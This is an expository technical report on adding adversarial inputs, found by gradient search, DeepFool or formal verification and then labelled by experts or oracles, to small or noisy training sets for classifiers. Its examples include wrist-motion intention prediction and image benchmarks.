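# Training on adversarial inputs labelled by experts or a labelling function when data are scarce and noisy

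## Why would anyone add adversarial inputs to a small or noisy training set?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. Programmers usually build one by supervised learning, in which a training procedure adjusts the program until its predictions match the labels on a set of example inputs. If the examples are few or faulty, the classifier is often wrong about inputs that differ only slightly from them. One remedy is to add adversarial inputs, which here means inputs found by searching for ones the current model is likely to misclassify. An expert or an automatic rule labels these inputs, and the model is retrained on the enlarged set.

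A robot working beside a person at an assembly bench may have to infer from the person's wrist movements whether they are reaching for a part or putting one together, since a wrong guess may send its arm to where a hand is about to be. Liu and Liu (2021), in *IADA*, trained a small neural network on a task of this kind. Each input was the path of both wrists over the last ten time steps, about 0.3 seconds, and the classes were assembling, retrieving, reaching and abnormal. The training data came from two recorded trials of one person doing one task, and a third trial was used for testing. If each wrist position has three coordinates, one input is a list of sixty numbers, and two trials cover very little of the space of such lists.

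### What training settles and what it leaves open

Write the classifier as $f_\theta$, where θ stands for the adjustable numbers inside it. A loss function $L(f_\theta(x), y)$ is small when the model's output for the input x fits the label y, and large when it does not. Training changes θ so as to lower the average over the n labelled examples, the training loss:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(f_\theta(x_i), y_i)$$

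The robot's owner cares about a different average, the loss on movements that workers will make once the robot is in use. Nobody can compute this beforehand, so people use test accuracy instead, which is the share of held-back examples that the model classifies correctly. Test accuracy is a good guide only to the extent that those examples are typical of the movements workers will make.

The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the model's prediction changes from one class to another. The true classes also have a boundary, and when there are only two classes, the model's mistakes are exactly the inputs that the two boundaries put in different classes. Wang and Dughmi (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries*, define error as the probability mass of the inputs on which the model and the truth disagree. A misplaced stretch of boundary therefore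 adds a lot of error where inputs are common and almost none where they are very rare.

A model can learn the wrong decision boundary because its training set is too small, leaves out whole regions of the input space, or is noisy. New applications usually start with little data. Roh, Heo and Whang (2018), in *A Survey on Data Collection for Machine Learning*, give the example of a factory that uses machine learning to inspect its products. Whenever a new product or a new kind of defect appears, there is little or nothing to train on, and labelling by hand is expensive and takes expertise. Even a large dataset can leave out whole regions. Ten thousand recordings of one right-handed worker, for example, would not show how other workers move. Liu and Liu point out that people with different habits and levels of skill move differently, and that recording all of them in every situation is expensive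 if not impossible.

Training data can contain attribute noise, meaning errors in the input values from causes such as failing sensors, and class noise, meaning wrong labels (*Distance and Similarity Measures Effect on the Performance of K-Nearest Neighbor Classifier*, 2017). For example, a camera that places the wrist two centimetres too far left produces attribute noise, and an annotator who presses the key for "reaching" half a second late produces class noise. According to *Enabling Smart Data* (2017), researchers generally consider class noise the more harmful of the two. In *Data Collection and Quality Challenges in Deep Learning* (2021), Whang, Roh and colleagues describe experiments in which accuracy stopped rising with more examples once label quality was low enough, so that only relabelling helped.

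A model can fit its training set perfectly without having the class boundary even roughly right. Suppose inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the true class changes from assembling to reaching at 0.35. The training set holds two examples, 0.2 (assembling) and 0.8 (reaching), so every threshold between them classifies both correctly. If training settles on the midpoint, 0.5, the model makes no error on its training data but gets every input between 0.35 and 0.5 wrong, which is 15% of all inputs if they are spread evenly. More training on the same two points adds no evidence that the threshold should move.

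Settles (2009), in *Active Learning Literature Survey*, calls the stretch from 0.2 to 0.8 the region of uncertainty, meaning the inputs on which two models of the same type can disagree although they agree on all the labelled data. In realistic problems this region is vast. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes networks that learn to tell an inner circle from an outer one when both circles lie in a flat plane inside three-dimensional space. The learned boundaries extended above and below the plane, where there were no training examples, and the plots fade wherever twenty retrainings disagreed about the class. Recorded wrist paths probably also occupy a small part of the input space, since a wrist cannot jump between time steps and so most lists of sixty numbers never occur. Sensor noise pushes inputs out of that part, to where the boundary is arbitrary.

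Models that fit a dataset equally well can also give conflicting predictions for the same individual, as *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) found in a study of medical data based on 1,500 trained models. The conflicts shrank when greater model capacity also improved accuracy, so they depend on the model as well as the data. Training for longer can also reduce accuracy on new data. In the wrist experiment, ordinary training reached 85.92% test accuracy after 1,000 passes through the data but only 81.55% after 5,000, which Liu and Liu attribute to overfitting. The result comes from one test trial with one person, so the size of the drop means little, but it does show that low training loss did not guarantee an accurate decision boundary.

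### Perturbed inputs and the usual training objective

If no training examples constrain the decision boundary, the obvious remedy is to add some near it. The search for them usually starts from a labelled example, called the root, and adds a small perturbation δ to it. The perturbation radius ε is the maximum allowed distance from the root.

Most of this literature measures distance by the $L_\infty$ norm, which is the largest change in any single coordinate. If the root is (0.40, 0.70) and the perturbed input is (0.43, 0.65), the coordinates differ by 0.03 and 0.05, so the $L_\infty$ distance is 0.05 and a search with ε = 0.05 can just reach this point. The straight-line distance is slightly larger, about 0.058. In two dimensions, the permitted region is a square of side 2ε centred on the root. In sixty dimensions, all sixty coordinates can shift by ε at once, which can produce a visibly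 different movement even when ε is small.

The standard way to train on such inputs comes from computer security. Researchers had found that changes to an image too small for a person to notice could make a network misclassify it, and they wanted networks that withstood this. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the goal as a single objective, which for the $L_\infty$ distance reads

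$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big]$$

The inner part attacks the current model by searching within radius ε of a root x for the perturbation that raises the loss most. The outer part adjusts θ to reduce the average loss under attack. In practice, the program perturbs a batch of examples, takes an ordinary training step on the perturbed versions instead of the originals, and then attacks the updated model again. The formula's main attraction is that if the loss ends up small for every permitted perturbation of an example, no attack within the radius can change the prediction for that example.

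The y inside the maximum is the root's label, copied to x + δ without anyone looking at x + δ. In this report, such a label is called an inherited label. The new example is correctly labelled only if the inherited label still applies to x + δ. Mądry and colleagues copied the label because they chose the permitted perturbations of an image to capture perceptual similarity, and if a person cannot see the change, the picture still shows the same thing. The wrist data have no comparable safeguard, since a few centimetres may be all that separates a hand fitting a part from a hand leaving to fetch the next one.

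Liu and Liu therefore replace the copied y with label(x′), a function that should return the true class of the perturbed input x′. If the model's prediction has changed but the true class is still the root's, x′ is a true adversary; if both have changed, it is a false adversary. The one-dimensional example yields a false adversary. Starting from the root at 0.2, a search with a large enough radius finds that the prediction flips just past 0.5. An expert labels that input "reaching", so the retrained threshold has to lie between 0.2 and 0.5, a range half as wide as before that still contains the true threshold. If the program had copied "assembling" from the root, retraining would have pushed the threshold above 0.5, further from the true one.

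When the new labels are checked, the method helps with some defects in the original data more than others. It suits small datasets because each new label is for an input where the decision boundary is uncertain. It also suits noisy inputs, since a sensor disturbance that changes the prediction but not the true class is a true adversary by definition. Large gaps in the data are harder to fill because the method searches only within ε of existing examples, though it can start new searches from newly labelled inputs. It does not correct wrong labels in the original set.

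### How this differs from augmentation and active learning

Ordinary data augmentation also makes new examples from old ones, by shifting or distorting a labelled image and keeping the label. People who know the domain often choose the transformations, and their knowledge justifies keeping the label. For example, someone has judged in advance that a slightly tilted 4 is still a 4. But the transformations don't depend on where the current model is weak, so the model already classifies many of the new examples correctly.

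Active learning instead pays for labels, but chooses carefully which inputs to label. In the pool-based form, the learner selects the most useful inputs from a large stock of real, unlabelled ones, for instance those nearest its current decision boundary, and a person labels them. Settles illustrates this with 400 points from two overlapping clouds. A model trained on 30 randomly chosen labels classified 70% of the remaining points correctly, and one trained on 30 labels chosen by active learning classified 90% correctly. The 70% looks like an unlucky draw, because a straight line midway between the clouds would get about 98%, so the example is better treated as an illustration than as a measurement of the benefit. The gain was smaller in his test on real text, where a model sorting 2,000 newsgroup messages into baseball and hockey reached 81% accuracy after 30 chosen labels and 73% after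 30 random ones, averaged over ten splits of the data.

For rare or dangerous movements, the pool may contain no inputs near the true border, in which case it doesn't help. In membership query synthesis, the learner generates its own queries instead of selecting them from a pool. Angluin gave the formal definition in 1988, in which the learner can submit any element and a source that is always right answers whether that element belongs to the concept. Theorists call such a source an oracle. The labelling oracle in this report is the same idealisation, and it gives the true class of any input or indicates that the input has none.

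A learner that chooses which inputs to have labelled can need far fewer labels. To locate a threshold on a line to within 1%, a learner with random examples needs on the order of a hundred labels, because few of the examples fall near the threshold. A learner that chooses its inputs can halve the remaining interval each time, so it needs about seven. Wang and Dughmi show that in two dimensions a learner can lose this advantage if it must choose from a fixed pool of unlabelled points. If the points lie on a circle, a straight line can separate any one of them from the rest, so the learner may have to ask about nearly all of them to find the one with a different label. If it can also ask about points off the circle, it can locate the line by something like bisection.

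But the proofs assume that every answer is correct, which no human labeller can guarantee. Some problems also gain nothing from invented queries. If the class fills one short interval somewhere on a line, every query outside the interval gets the same answer, so the learner has to keep querying until one lands inside. Searching only near roots is a restricted kind of query synthesis, so this result applies to it too.

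An older, practical objection is that people may be unable to label synthesised inputs. Settles describes a 1992 study in which Baum and Lang asked people to label handwritten characters synthesised by a learning program. Many of the images contained no recognisable symbol, only hybrids of several. Query synthesis did much better where no person had to interpret the query. Settles also describes work by King and colleagues (2004), who used a laboratory robot to devise growth experiments on yeast mutants and record whether each mutant thrived. This cost a hundredth as much as choosing experiments at random.

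For tasks that do need human judgement, one option is to keep the invented inputs close to real ones. *Learning using Local Membership Queries* (2012) allows queries only about points that differ from a data example in a few coordinates. (An $L_\infty$ radius instead lets every coordinate change, but only by a small amount.) Allowing one more coordinate to change makes the learner strictly more powerful, so staying local limits what it can learn. Most known algorithms that learn from queries also depend on distant ones. *Learning Using 1-Local Membership Queries* (2015) attributes earlier poor results to artificial inputs that people could not interpret, and suggests, without proving it, that staying close to real examples may solve this. Even a small perturbation of a wrist trajectory can still produce a movement that no human arm could make.

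Training on labelled adversarial inputs is most similar to these local queries, because it stays close to real examples and, in its careful versions, asks a labeller for the label. It also searches for the current model's mistakes. Every version requires choosing which inputs to add and who labels them. Mądry and colleagues add the input with the highest loss inside the radius and give it the root's label. Liu and Liu add the nearest input that changes the prediction, and ask a person to label some of these inputs.

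## How are the inputs worth labelling found?

There are too many inputs near a root for a program to find one that fools the model by trying them all. If each of the sixty coordinates in a wrist path could only rise by ε, fall by ε or stay the same, there would already be 3⁶⁰ inputs, about 4 × 10²⁸. People can invent inputs that might fool a model, but a program needs a guide, and most methods use the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. This gradient gives, for each coordinate, the rate at which the loss would rise if that coordinate increased. Training also uses gradients, but it changes θ and holds the examples fixed, whereas the search changes the input and holds θ fixed.

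### Following the gradient of the loss

The simplest search takes one step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, called it the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x), y)\big)$$

Every coordinate moves by the full ε, upwards if that raises the loss and downwards otherwise. Suppose a model with two inputs computes the score 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5 and predicts "reaching" when the score is positive and "assembling" when it is negative. The root (0.40, 0.70) is labelled "assembling" and has a score of −1. Raising either coordinate raises the loss, so with ε = 0.3 the new input is (0.70, 1.00), where the score is 1.1 and the prediction changes to "reaching". With ε = 0.1 the new input is (0.50, 0.80), and the prediction stays "assembling" because the score is −0.3.

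Such small steps work because their effects add up across coordinates. In a linear model, the score changes by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, so with sixty coordinates it changes by sixty times the average effect of one. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out. Goodfellow and colleagues tested a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s with 1.6% error. One step with ε = 0.25, on pixels that run from 0 to 1, raised the error to 99%. They also trained a network on images with random noise of ±ε in each pixel. It still misclassified 86.2% of FGSM inputs, while a network trained on FGSM inputs misclassified 17.9%.

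For a two-class linear model, the single step finds the highest loss within the radius. For a neural network, it only approximates this, since the gradient at the root may point the wrong way a short distance from it. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) notes that the method was designed for speed, not to find the smallest perturbation. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) points out that a larger ε fools the model more often but makes the change more visible.

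Projected gradient descent (PGD), the search that Mądry and colleagues used for the inner part of their objective, takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi\Big(x^{(t)} + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x^{(t)}), y)\big)\Big)$$

Here α is the step size, and the projection Π moves any coordinate more than ε from the root back to the limit. In the two-input example, steps of 0.1 lead through (0.50, 0.80) and (0.60, 0.90) to (0.70, 1.00), and the projection undoes every later step. A linear model has the same gradient everywhere, so the search ends where FGSM did. In a network, the gradient changes along the way, so later steps can correct earlier ones.

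PGD may stop at a local maximum, where no small step raises the loss although a higher value exists elsewhere within the radius. Mądry and colleagues tested this by starting the search from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The searches ended far apart but at very similar losses. The researchers conjectured that no method using only gradients would do much better, though they granted that isolated higher maxima could exist. One root can therefore supply many different inputs to label, with almost no difference in loss to help choose among them.

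Searching in more steps takes more computing time, since ten steps need ten gradients per example. According to *Efficient Adversarial Training with Data Pruning* (Kaufmann, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), training on adversarial inputs could take up to thirty times as much computation as ordinary training. Their experiments used a single FGSM step from a random starting point, which needs one gradient. A strong attack can take up to thousands of steps when the aim is to measure accurately how well a model withstands attack, according to *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025). A search for inputs to label can stop much sooner, because it only has to find some input that the model gets wrong.

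### The nearest crossing or the highest loss

Instead of raising the loss as far as possible, a search can look for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, started from the case that has an exact answer. If a linear model's score is f(x) = w·x + b and the prediction depends on its sign, the shortest way from the root x₀ to the decision boundary is

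$$r = -\frac{f(x_0)}{\lVert w\rVert_2^2}\,w$$

In the example, w is (3, 4) and the score at the root is −1, so r is (0.12, 0.16). Adding r to the root gives (0.52, 0.86), where the score is zero. The straight-line distance between the two points is 0.2. Under the $L_\infty$ norm, the smallest perturbation that reaches a score of zero raises both coordinates by 1/7, or about 0.143.

For a neural network, DeepFool approximates the model near the current point with a linear one, moves the point to the approximation's boundary, and repeats until the prediction changes. It then lengthens the total perturbation by 2% so that the result does not lie exactly on the boundary. With more than two classes, it estimates the distance to the boundary with each rival class in every round and moves towards the closest. DeepFool may not find the nearest point on the model's boundary, because each step uses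 only the model's local shape.

DeepFool, the method of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, found much smaller perturbations than FGSM. On one network that read handwritten digits, DeepFool's average perturbation was 20% of the length of the image vector and took 110 milliseconds to find, compared with 100% and 20 milliseconds for FGSM. The comparison favours DeepFool because it used straight-line length, which FGSM is not designed to minimise, and because it applied FGSM with the same ε for every image, large enough to fool the network on 90% of them.

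Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, proposed what they called friendly adversarial data, which minimise the loss among the inputs that the model misclassifies by some margin ρ:

$$\tilde{x} = \arg\min_{\lVert x'-x\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(f_\theta(x'), y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad L(f_\theta(x'), y) - \min_{k} L(f_\theta(x'), k) \ge \rho$$

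The condition requires some other class k to fit the model's output better than the root's label y does, by at least ρ. Among the inputs that meet this condition, the formula selects the one with the lowest loss, which may not be the one nearest to the root. In practice, Zhang and colleagues ran PGD and stopped it once the prediction changed, or up to three steps later.

Zhang and colleagues stopped the search early because PGD often carries an input well across the decision boundary, into a region full of ordinary examples of another class. Training on such inputs teaches the model to give opposite answers to very similar inputs. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a network trained with early stopping classified 89.34% of ordinary test images correctly, against 87.30% for one trained with the full search. Under a 20-step attack, the figures were 46.13% and 45.80%. The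 full-search results came from an earlier paper, so small differences mean little. In Zhang and colleagues' own comparison of stopping points, continuing for more than two steps after the prediction changed kept lowering accuracy on ordinary images and hardly improved resistance to attack.

The choice of search matters in the one-dimensional example, where the training examples are at 0.2 (assembling) and 0.8 (reaching) and the true threshold is 0.35. Starting from 0.2 with ε = 0.5, a nearest-crossing search stops just past the learned threshold of 0.5, while PGD continues to the limit of 0.7 because the loss keeps rising. An expert would label both inputs "reaching". If retraining again puts the threshold midway between the closest examples of the two classes, the first input moves it to the true value of 0.35, but the second moves it only to 0.45.

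If both inputs inherit the label "assembling", the threshold moves the wrong way, to 0.65 with the nearest crossing and to 0.75 with the highest-loss input. But if the true threshold were 0.75, "assembling" would be the correct label for both inputs. The highest-loss input would then move the threshold to its true value, while the nearest crossing would move it only to 0.65.

Training on the highest-loss input with an inherited label therefore assumes that the true class stays the same throughout the permitted region. Training on the nearest crossing assumes this only up to the point where the prediction changes. This weaker assumption can still be false, as in the example with the true threshold at 0.35. Neither assumption is needed when an expert supplies the label, but the expert has to be able to recognise the input, and a larger perturbation may make that harder.

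In *Data Efficient Human Intention Prediction*, Liu and Liu (2021) chose the nearest point across the model's decision boundary, measured in $L_\infty$ distance, because an input is more confusing to the model when a smaller change can alter the prediction. Their program also uses this distance to start with the weakest parts of the boundary.

### Formal verification

A gradient search can miss adversarial inputs, so finding none doesn't prove that none exist. Formal verification can settle whether any do. A verifier takes a network, a root and a radius, and either returns a counterexample (an input within that radius of the root on which the prediction changes) or proves that there isn't one.

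One exact method applies to networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs). Each unit takes a weighted sum z of its inputs and outputs a = max(0, z). The weighted sums are linear, and so is the requirement that each coordinate stay within ε of the root, so the bend at zero is the only obstacle to a linear program, for which fast solvers exist. To deal with the bend, the verifier first works out a lower limit l and an upper limit u for z within the radius. If l is negative and u is positive, it adds a variable d that can only be 0 or 1, along with four constraints:

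$$a \ge 0, \qquad a \ge z, \qquad a \le u\,d, \qquad a \le z - l\,(1-d)$$

When d = 1, the second and fourth constraints force a to equal z. When d = 0, the first and third force a to be 0. The constraints also rule out the wrong choice of d. If z = 1 and d = 0, for instance, a would have to be at least 1 and at most 0.

With one such set for every unit, the network becomes a mixed-integer linear program, in which some variables can take any value and others only whole numbers. Another linear constraint requires a rival class to score at least as high as the predicted one. The solver finds the nearest crossing of the decision boundary by minimising the largest change to any input coordinate. Liu and Liu name MIPVerify and NSVerify as verifiers that use this method to solve the problem exactly.

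The search is hard because the number of combinations doubles with every unit whose z can be either positive or negative, so 32 such units allow about 4 billion combinations and 128 allow about 3 × 10³⁸. Solvers rule out most of these without examining each one, but in the worst case the work still grows exponentially. A smaller radius reduces the work because fewer units can change sign. Verifiers can also relax the problem, for example by letting d take any value between 0 and 1. This gives a linear program whose solutions include everything the network can do, along with some things that are impossible for it. If the relaxed program has no solution, there is no counterexample, but a solution may describe something the real network never does.

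The proof shows only that the model's prediction stays the same within the radius. That prediction can still be wrong for some inputs there, and searching for changed predictions will not find those errors.

### Inputs from simulators and unlabelled pools

All these searches produce an input whose true class nobody has yet confirmed. A simulator avoids this problem because it sets the contents of a scene before drawing it, so the correct labels are already known. Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation*, used this approach to improve a network that located cars in road images. Their program chose values for fourteen quantities, including the background, the brightness, and the number and positions of the cars, and then drew the image. If the network's detections were poor enough, the program added the image and its correct labels to a set for retraining.

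The network had trained on 1,500 simulated images. On an ordinary test set, its precision (the share of its detections that matched a real car) and recall (the share of cars it detected) were both above 98%. The program still found many images from the same simulator on which the network did badly. On a held-back set of these, precision was 64% and recall 76%. Retraining with cropped, flipped and blurred copies of the original images raised precision to 70% and recall to 81%. Retraining with 750 counterexamples, found by spreading the trial settings evenly over the possible range, raised them to 80% and 88%.

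Dreossi and colleagues also repeated the cycle of searching and retraining. The first search took about 6 hours, the second 14 and the third 26, and they gave up on the fourth after more than 50. They read this as informal evidence that the network had improved. It also means that further counterexamples took longer to find. To speed up the search, they recorded the features of past failures in an "error table" and sampled more often from similar settings. This method found 329 counterexamples in 10,000 tries, against 103 for uniform random sampling. *VERIFAI* (2019) describes a toolkit that includes the same method.

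The simulator's search did not start from a root, so it could fill gaps that no small perturbation would reach. Its labels are correct by construction, but only for simulated scenes. Training and testing both used simulated images, so it remained unclear whether the gains would carry over to photographs of real roads.

Where there is no simulator but plenty of unlabelled data, the same searches can be used for pool-based active learning, by estimating how far each real input lies from the decision boundary. *Adversarial Active Learning for Deep Networks* (Ducoffe and Precioso, 2018) presents one version, DeepFool Active Learning (DFAL). DeepFool suits this task because it needs only the model's prediction, not a label. DFAL runs DeepFool on a random sample of unlabelled images, and a person labels those with the smallest perturbations. DFAL then adds each labelled image and its perturbed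 copy to the training set with the same label, so each label from the person provides two training examples.

A small network trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, reached 98.02% test accuracy with 1,000 purchased labels when DFAL chose the images, and 95.31% when they were chosen at random. A rival method that chose images to cover the dataset as evenly as possible reached 98.03%, but took six to seven times as long to select them. In Ducoffe and Precioso's own results, random selection beat DFAL when one network learned to tell shoes from bags with 100 labels (95.50% against 94.62%), although they wrote that DFAL always beat random selection.

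They also claimed that the copied labels "cannot corrupt the training set", since an adversarial input by definition has the same class as its root. But DeepFool stops when the prediction changes, and it cannot check the true class. The copies of digits and drawings probably did keep their class in most cases, because DFAL selects the images that need the smallest changes, but the definition does not guarantee this for other data.

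### Ten adversarial inputs for each purchased label

Spiegelman, Amir and Katz (2025), in *On Improving Deep Active Learning with Formal Verification*, extended the idea by adding up to ten adversarial inputs for each requested label. They gave each adversarial input the label of the input it was derived from. They compared inputs from a verifier called Marabou with inputs from FGSM, on MNIST, FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10.

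In each of 20 rounds, the program selected 50 images for labelling (1,000 for CIFAR-10) and then retrained the network. To get several inputs from one root, it ran the verifier repeatedly, each time excluding a small region around the inputs already found. If the verifier found nothing, the program enlarged the radius slightly and tried again. FGSM instead produced its ten inputs by taking steps of different lengths in a single direction.

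Spiegelman and colleagues tried this with three ways of choosing the images: random selection, DFAL, and BADGE, which picks images that would change the network's last layer a lot and that differ from one another.

They scored each combination by the area under the accuracy-budget curve, which plots test accuracy against the number of labels obtained so far. The area, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, is roughly the average accuracy over the course of labelling. A method can therefore score well by learning quickly from the first few labels, even if others catch up by the end.

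| Selection | Added inputs | MNIST | FashionMNIST | CIFAR-10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BADGE | none | 0.8250 | 0.7294 | 0.3723 | 0.6423 |
| BADGE | FGSM | 0.8708 | 0.7729 | 0.3637 | 0.6691 |
| BADGE | verifier | 0.8738 | 0.7812 | 0.3820 | 0.6790 |
| DFAL | its own single copy | 0.8554 | 0.7533 | 0.3767 | 0.6618 |
| DFAL | FGSM | 0.8720 | 0.7681 | 0.3664 | 0.6688 |
| DFAL | verifier | 0.8680 | 0.7626 | 0.3768 | 0.6691 |
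| Random | none | 0.8079 | 0.7203 | 0.3706 | 0.6329 |
| Random | FGSM | 0.8522 | 0.7575 | 0.3697 | 0.6598 |
| Random | verifier | 0.8408 | 0.7640 | 0.3878 | 0.6642 |

Most of the average gain came from adding adversarial inputs at all. With BADGE, FGSM inputs raised the average by 0.0268 and verifier inputs added another 0.0099. With random selection, the corresponding gains were 0.0269 and 0.0044. FGSM inputs scored higher than verifier inputs in three of the nine comparisons: DFAL on MNIST, DFAL on FashionMNIST, and random selection on MNIST. But on CIFAR-10, FGSM inputs lowered the score with all three selection methods, while verifier inputs raised it with BADGE and random selection and left it unchanged with DFAL.

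The experiment also separates the effects of DFAL's two parts. Selecting images by distance to the boundary, without adding copies, gave an average of 0.6394, only 0.0065 above random selection. Adding one perturbed copy per image raised the average by a further 0.0224, so the copies helped more than the selection did. Spiegelman and colleagues' own selection method, FVAAL, estimates the distance by finding the shortest FGSM step that changes the prediction. With verifier inputs added, it averaged 0.6736.

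Spiegelman and colleagues suggest that the verifier did better because its inputs were more varied. Inside the trained networks, the verifier's inputs did lie further apart on average than those from FGSM, although each measurement used a different network. But with BADGE and random selection, the verifier also started from a radius of only 0.01, whereas the FGSM steps ranged from 0.05 to 0.1. The verifier may therefore have done better because its inputs were closer to their roots, and so less likely to have the wrong label or to stray far from real images. With DFAL, where the verifier searched at least 0.05 from the root, its average advantage shrank to 0.0003. That fits the second explanation but does not prove it, and deciding between the two would require a comparison at equal radii.

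The scores are averages over five repeats, with no measure of how much the repeats varied, so the smaller differences could be chance. The networks were also tiny, with a single hidden layer of 32 units, or 128 for CIFAR-10, where the scores stayed below 0.39. Even so, each verifier query had a time limit of 30 minutes. On MNIST, ten queries for each of the 1,000 selected images would have taken 5,000 hours of computing per run if every query had used the full limit. Most queries presumably finished far sooner, but the paper gives no total running time, so it is unclear whether the verifier's extra gain cost less than buying a few more labels.

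## When does a perturbed input keep its class, and who can tell?

Spiegelman and colleagues copied labels to their adversarial inputs, and those labels were correct only if the perturbation did not change the true class. How far an input can move before its class changes depends on the task, and a search that uses only the model's predictions doesn't measure that distance.

### The labelling oracle

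Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, made the question precise by writing the labelling oracle as a function:

$$\mathcal{O}:\ \mathbb{R}^d \to \{1,\dots,C\}\cup\{\bot\}$$

Here d is the number of coordinates, C is the number of classes, and ⊥ is the answer "no valid class". For handwritten digits, the oracle represents human judgement, and people would answer ⊥ to a grey smear. The oracle also classifies many inputs that no dataset contains. For instance, the digits in MNIST are centred and upright, but people can also read digits that are off-centre and tilted.

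It is less obvious when the oracle should answer ⊥ for the wrist data. A perturbation that shifts the wrist 1 cm left in one time step and 1 cm right in the next adds a 2 cm jump every 0.03 seconds, and no arm shakes like that. If the oracle classifies movements, its answer is ⊥, but if it classifies recordings, the answer may still be "assembling", because a bad sensor could have added the jumps. Whoever sets up the labelling has to choose between these interpretations, and the second seems more useful for a robot that must act on noisy recordings.

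The oracle gives a way to say how much room a root has. If y is the root's class, the smallest class-changing perturbation has size

$$\varepsilon^*(x) = \min\{\lVert\Delta\rVert : \mathcal{O}(x+\Delta)\notin\{y,\bot\}\}$$

In the one-dimensional example, the true class changes from assembling to reaching at 0.35, so ε* is 0.15 for the root at 0.2 and 0.45 for the root at 0.8. The model's threshold is at 0.5, which is 0.3 from each root. A search for changed predictions gives only this distance of 0.3, so it can't determine ε* for either root.

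An inherited label is correct for every perturbation smaller than ε*(x), except where the input has no valid class. Beyond that distance, the label can be correct in one direction and wrong in another. For example, moving the root from 0.2 to 0 is a change larger than ε*, but the class remains "assembling".

If the model classifies the root correctly and the perturbed input has a valid class, there are four possible outcomes:

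| | True class unchanged | True class changed |
|---|---|---|
| **Prediction changed** | true adversary | false adversary |
| **Prediction unchanged** | correctly classified input | invariance-based adversarial example |

With two classes, the model is right about every false adversary and the inherited label is wrong, because the prediction and the true class have both switched to the only other class. With more classes, the model can also be wrong, for example if the true class has become "retrieving" but the model predicts "reaching".

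The same input can belong in different cells depending on the root. At 0.4, the model predicts "assembling" but the true class is reaching. This input is a true adversary if the root is 0.8, because only the prediction has changed, and an invariance-based adversarial example if the root is 0.2, because only the true class has changed. A search that stops when the prediction changes will therefore stop at the first misclassified input if it starts from 0.8, but will pass over every misclassified input if it starts from 0.2.

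An earlier version of the study, *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019), required an ordinary adversarial example to keep its true class. The 2020 definition requires only that the prediction change within the radius, and states the unchanged class as an assumption. This is closer to what programs do, since a program can check the prediction and the distance but has no oracle for the true class.

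### Two definitions of robust error

A model's robust error is the share of inputs for which something goes wrong within the radius. Researchers have used two definitions of "wrong". Let h(z) be the model's prediction for an input z, c(z) its true class, D the distribution of inputs and $B_\varepsilon(x)$ the set of inputs within ε of x. The constant-in-the-ball error compares predictions with the class of the root:

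$$\Pr_{x\sim D}\big[\exists z\in B_\varepsilon(x):\ h(z)\neq c(x)\big]$$

The exact-in-the-ball error compares each prediction with the true class at the same point:

$$\Pr_{x\sim D}\big[\exists z\in B_\varepsilon(x):\ h(z)\neq c(z)\big]$$

The two definitions give different results for the root at 0.2 when ε is 0.2, so that the permitted region runs from 0 to 0.4. A perfect model, with its threshold at 0.35, predicts "reaching" at 0.4. The first definition counts this as an error because the root is an assembling movement. The second counts it as correct because an input at 0.4 is a reaching movement. The model with its threshold at 0.5 predicts "assembling" throughout the region. This satisfies the first definition, but the second counts the predictions from 0.35 to 0.4 as errors.

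If inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, both models have a constant-in-the-ball error of 40%, so this measure gives no reason to prefer the perfect model. The exact-in-the-ball error is 0% for the perfect model and 55% for the other.

*When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2022) suggests the constant-in-the-ball definition for tasks with a wide margin between the classes, and the exact-in-the-ball definition where many inputs lie close to the true boundary. The two definitions give the same error if every nearby input has a valid class and ε is smaller than ε*(x) for every root. Wrist movements probably need the exact definition, since a hand passes from assembling to reaching without a gap. But the constant definition is much easier to use because it needs only the labels of the test examples. The training objective of Mądry and colleagues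 relies on it.

Having someone who labels nearby inputs correctly may not be enough to guarantee a low exact-in-the-ball error. Gourdeau and colleagues studied conjunctions, which are rules such as "bits 2, 5 and 9 are all on". They found that even with correct labels for any input near a training example, the number of examples and queries a learner needs grows exponentially with the number of bits an adversary can flip. This result assumes that every combination of on and off bits is equally likely.

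They then gave the learner a stronger oracle, which compares the model with the truth throughout a region around a training example and either confirms that they agree or returns a counterexample. This made learning possible for any distribution of inputs, as long as the oracle checked the adversary's full radius. With any smaller radius, such learning was impossible for many kinds of rule. An expert who sees only the inputs on which the prediction changed can only partly replace this oracle.

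### Handwritten digits that changed class within the radius

Tramèr and colleagues tested whether commonly used radii were smaller than ε*. They chose MNIST because it was the only image dataset on which researchers had trained networks to withstand fairly large perturbations. For each of 100 test digits, a program tried small rotations, shifts, shears and changes of size to find a close match among the training images of other classes. It then altered the test digit to look more like the match. The program did not use any of the classifiers that the researchers later tested.

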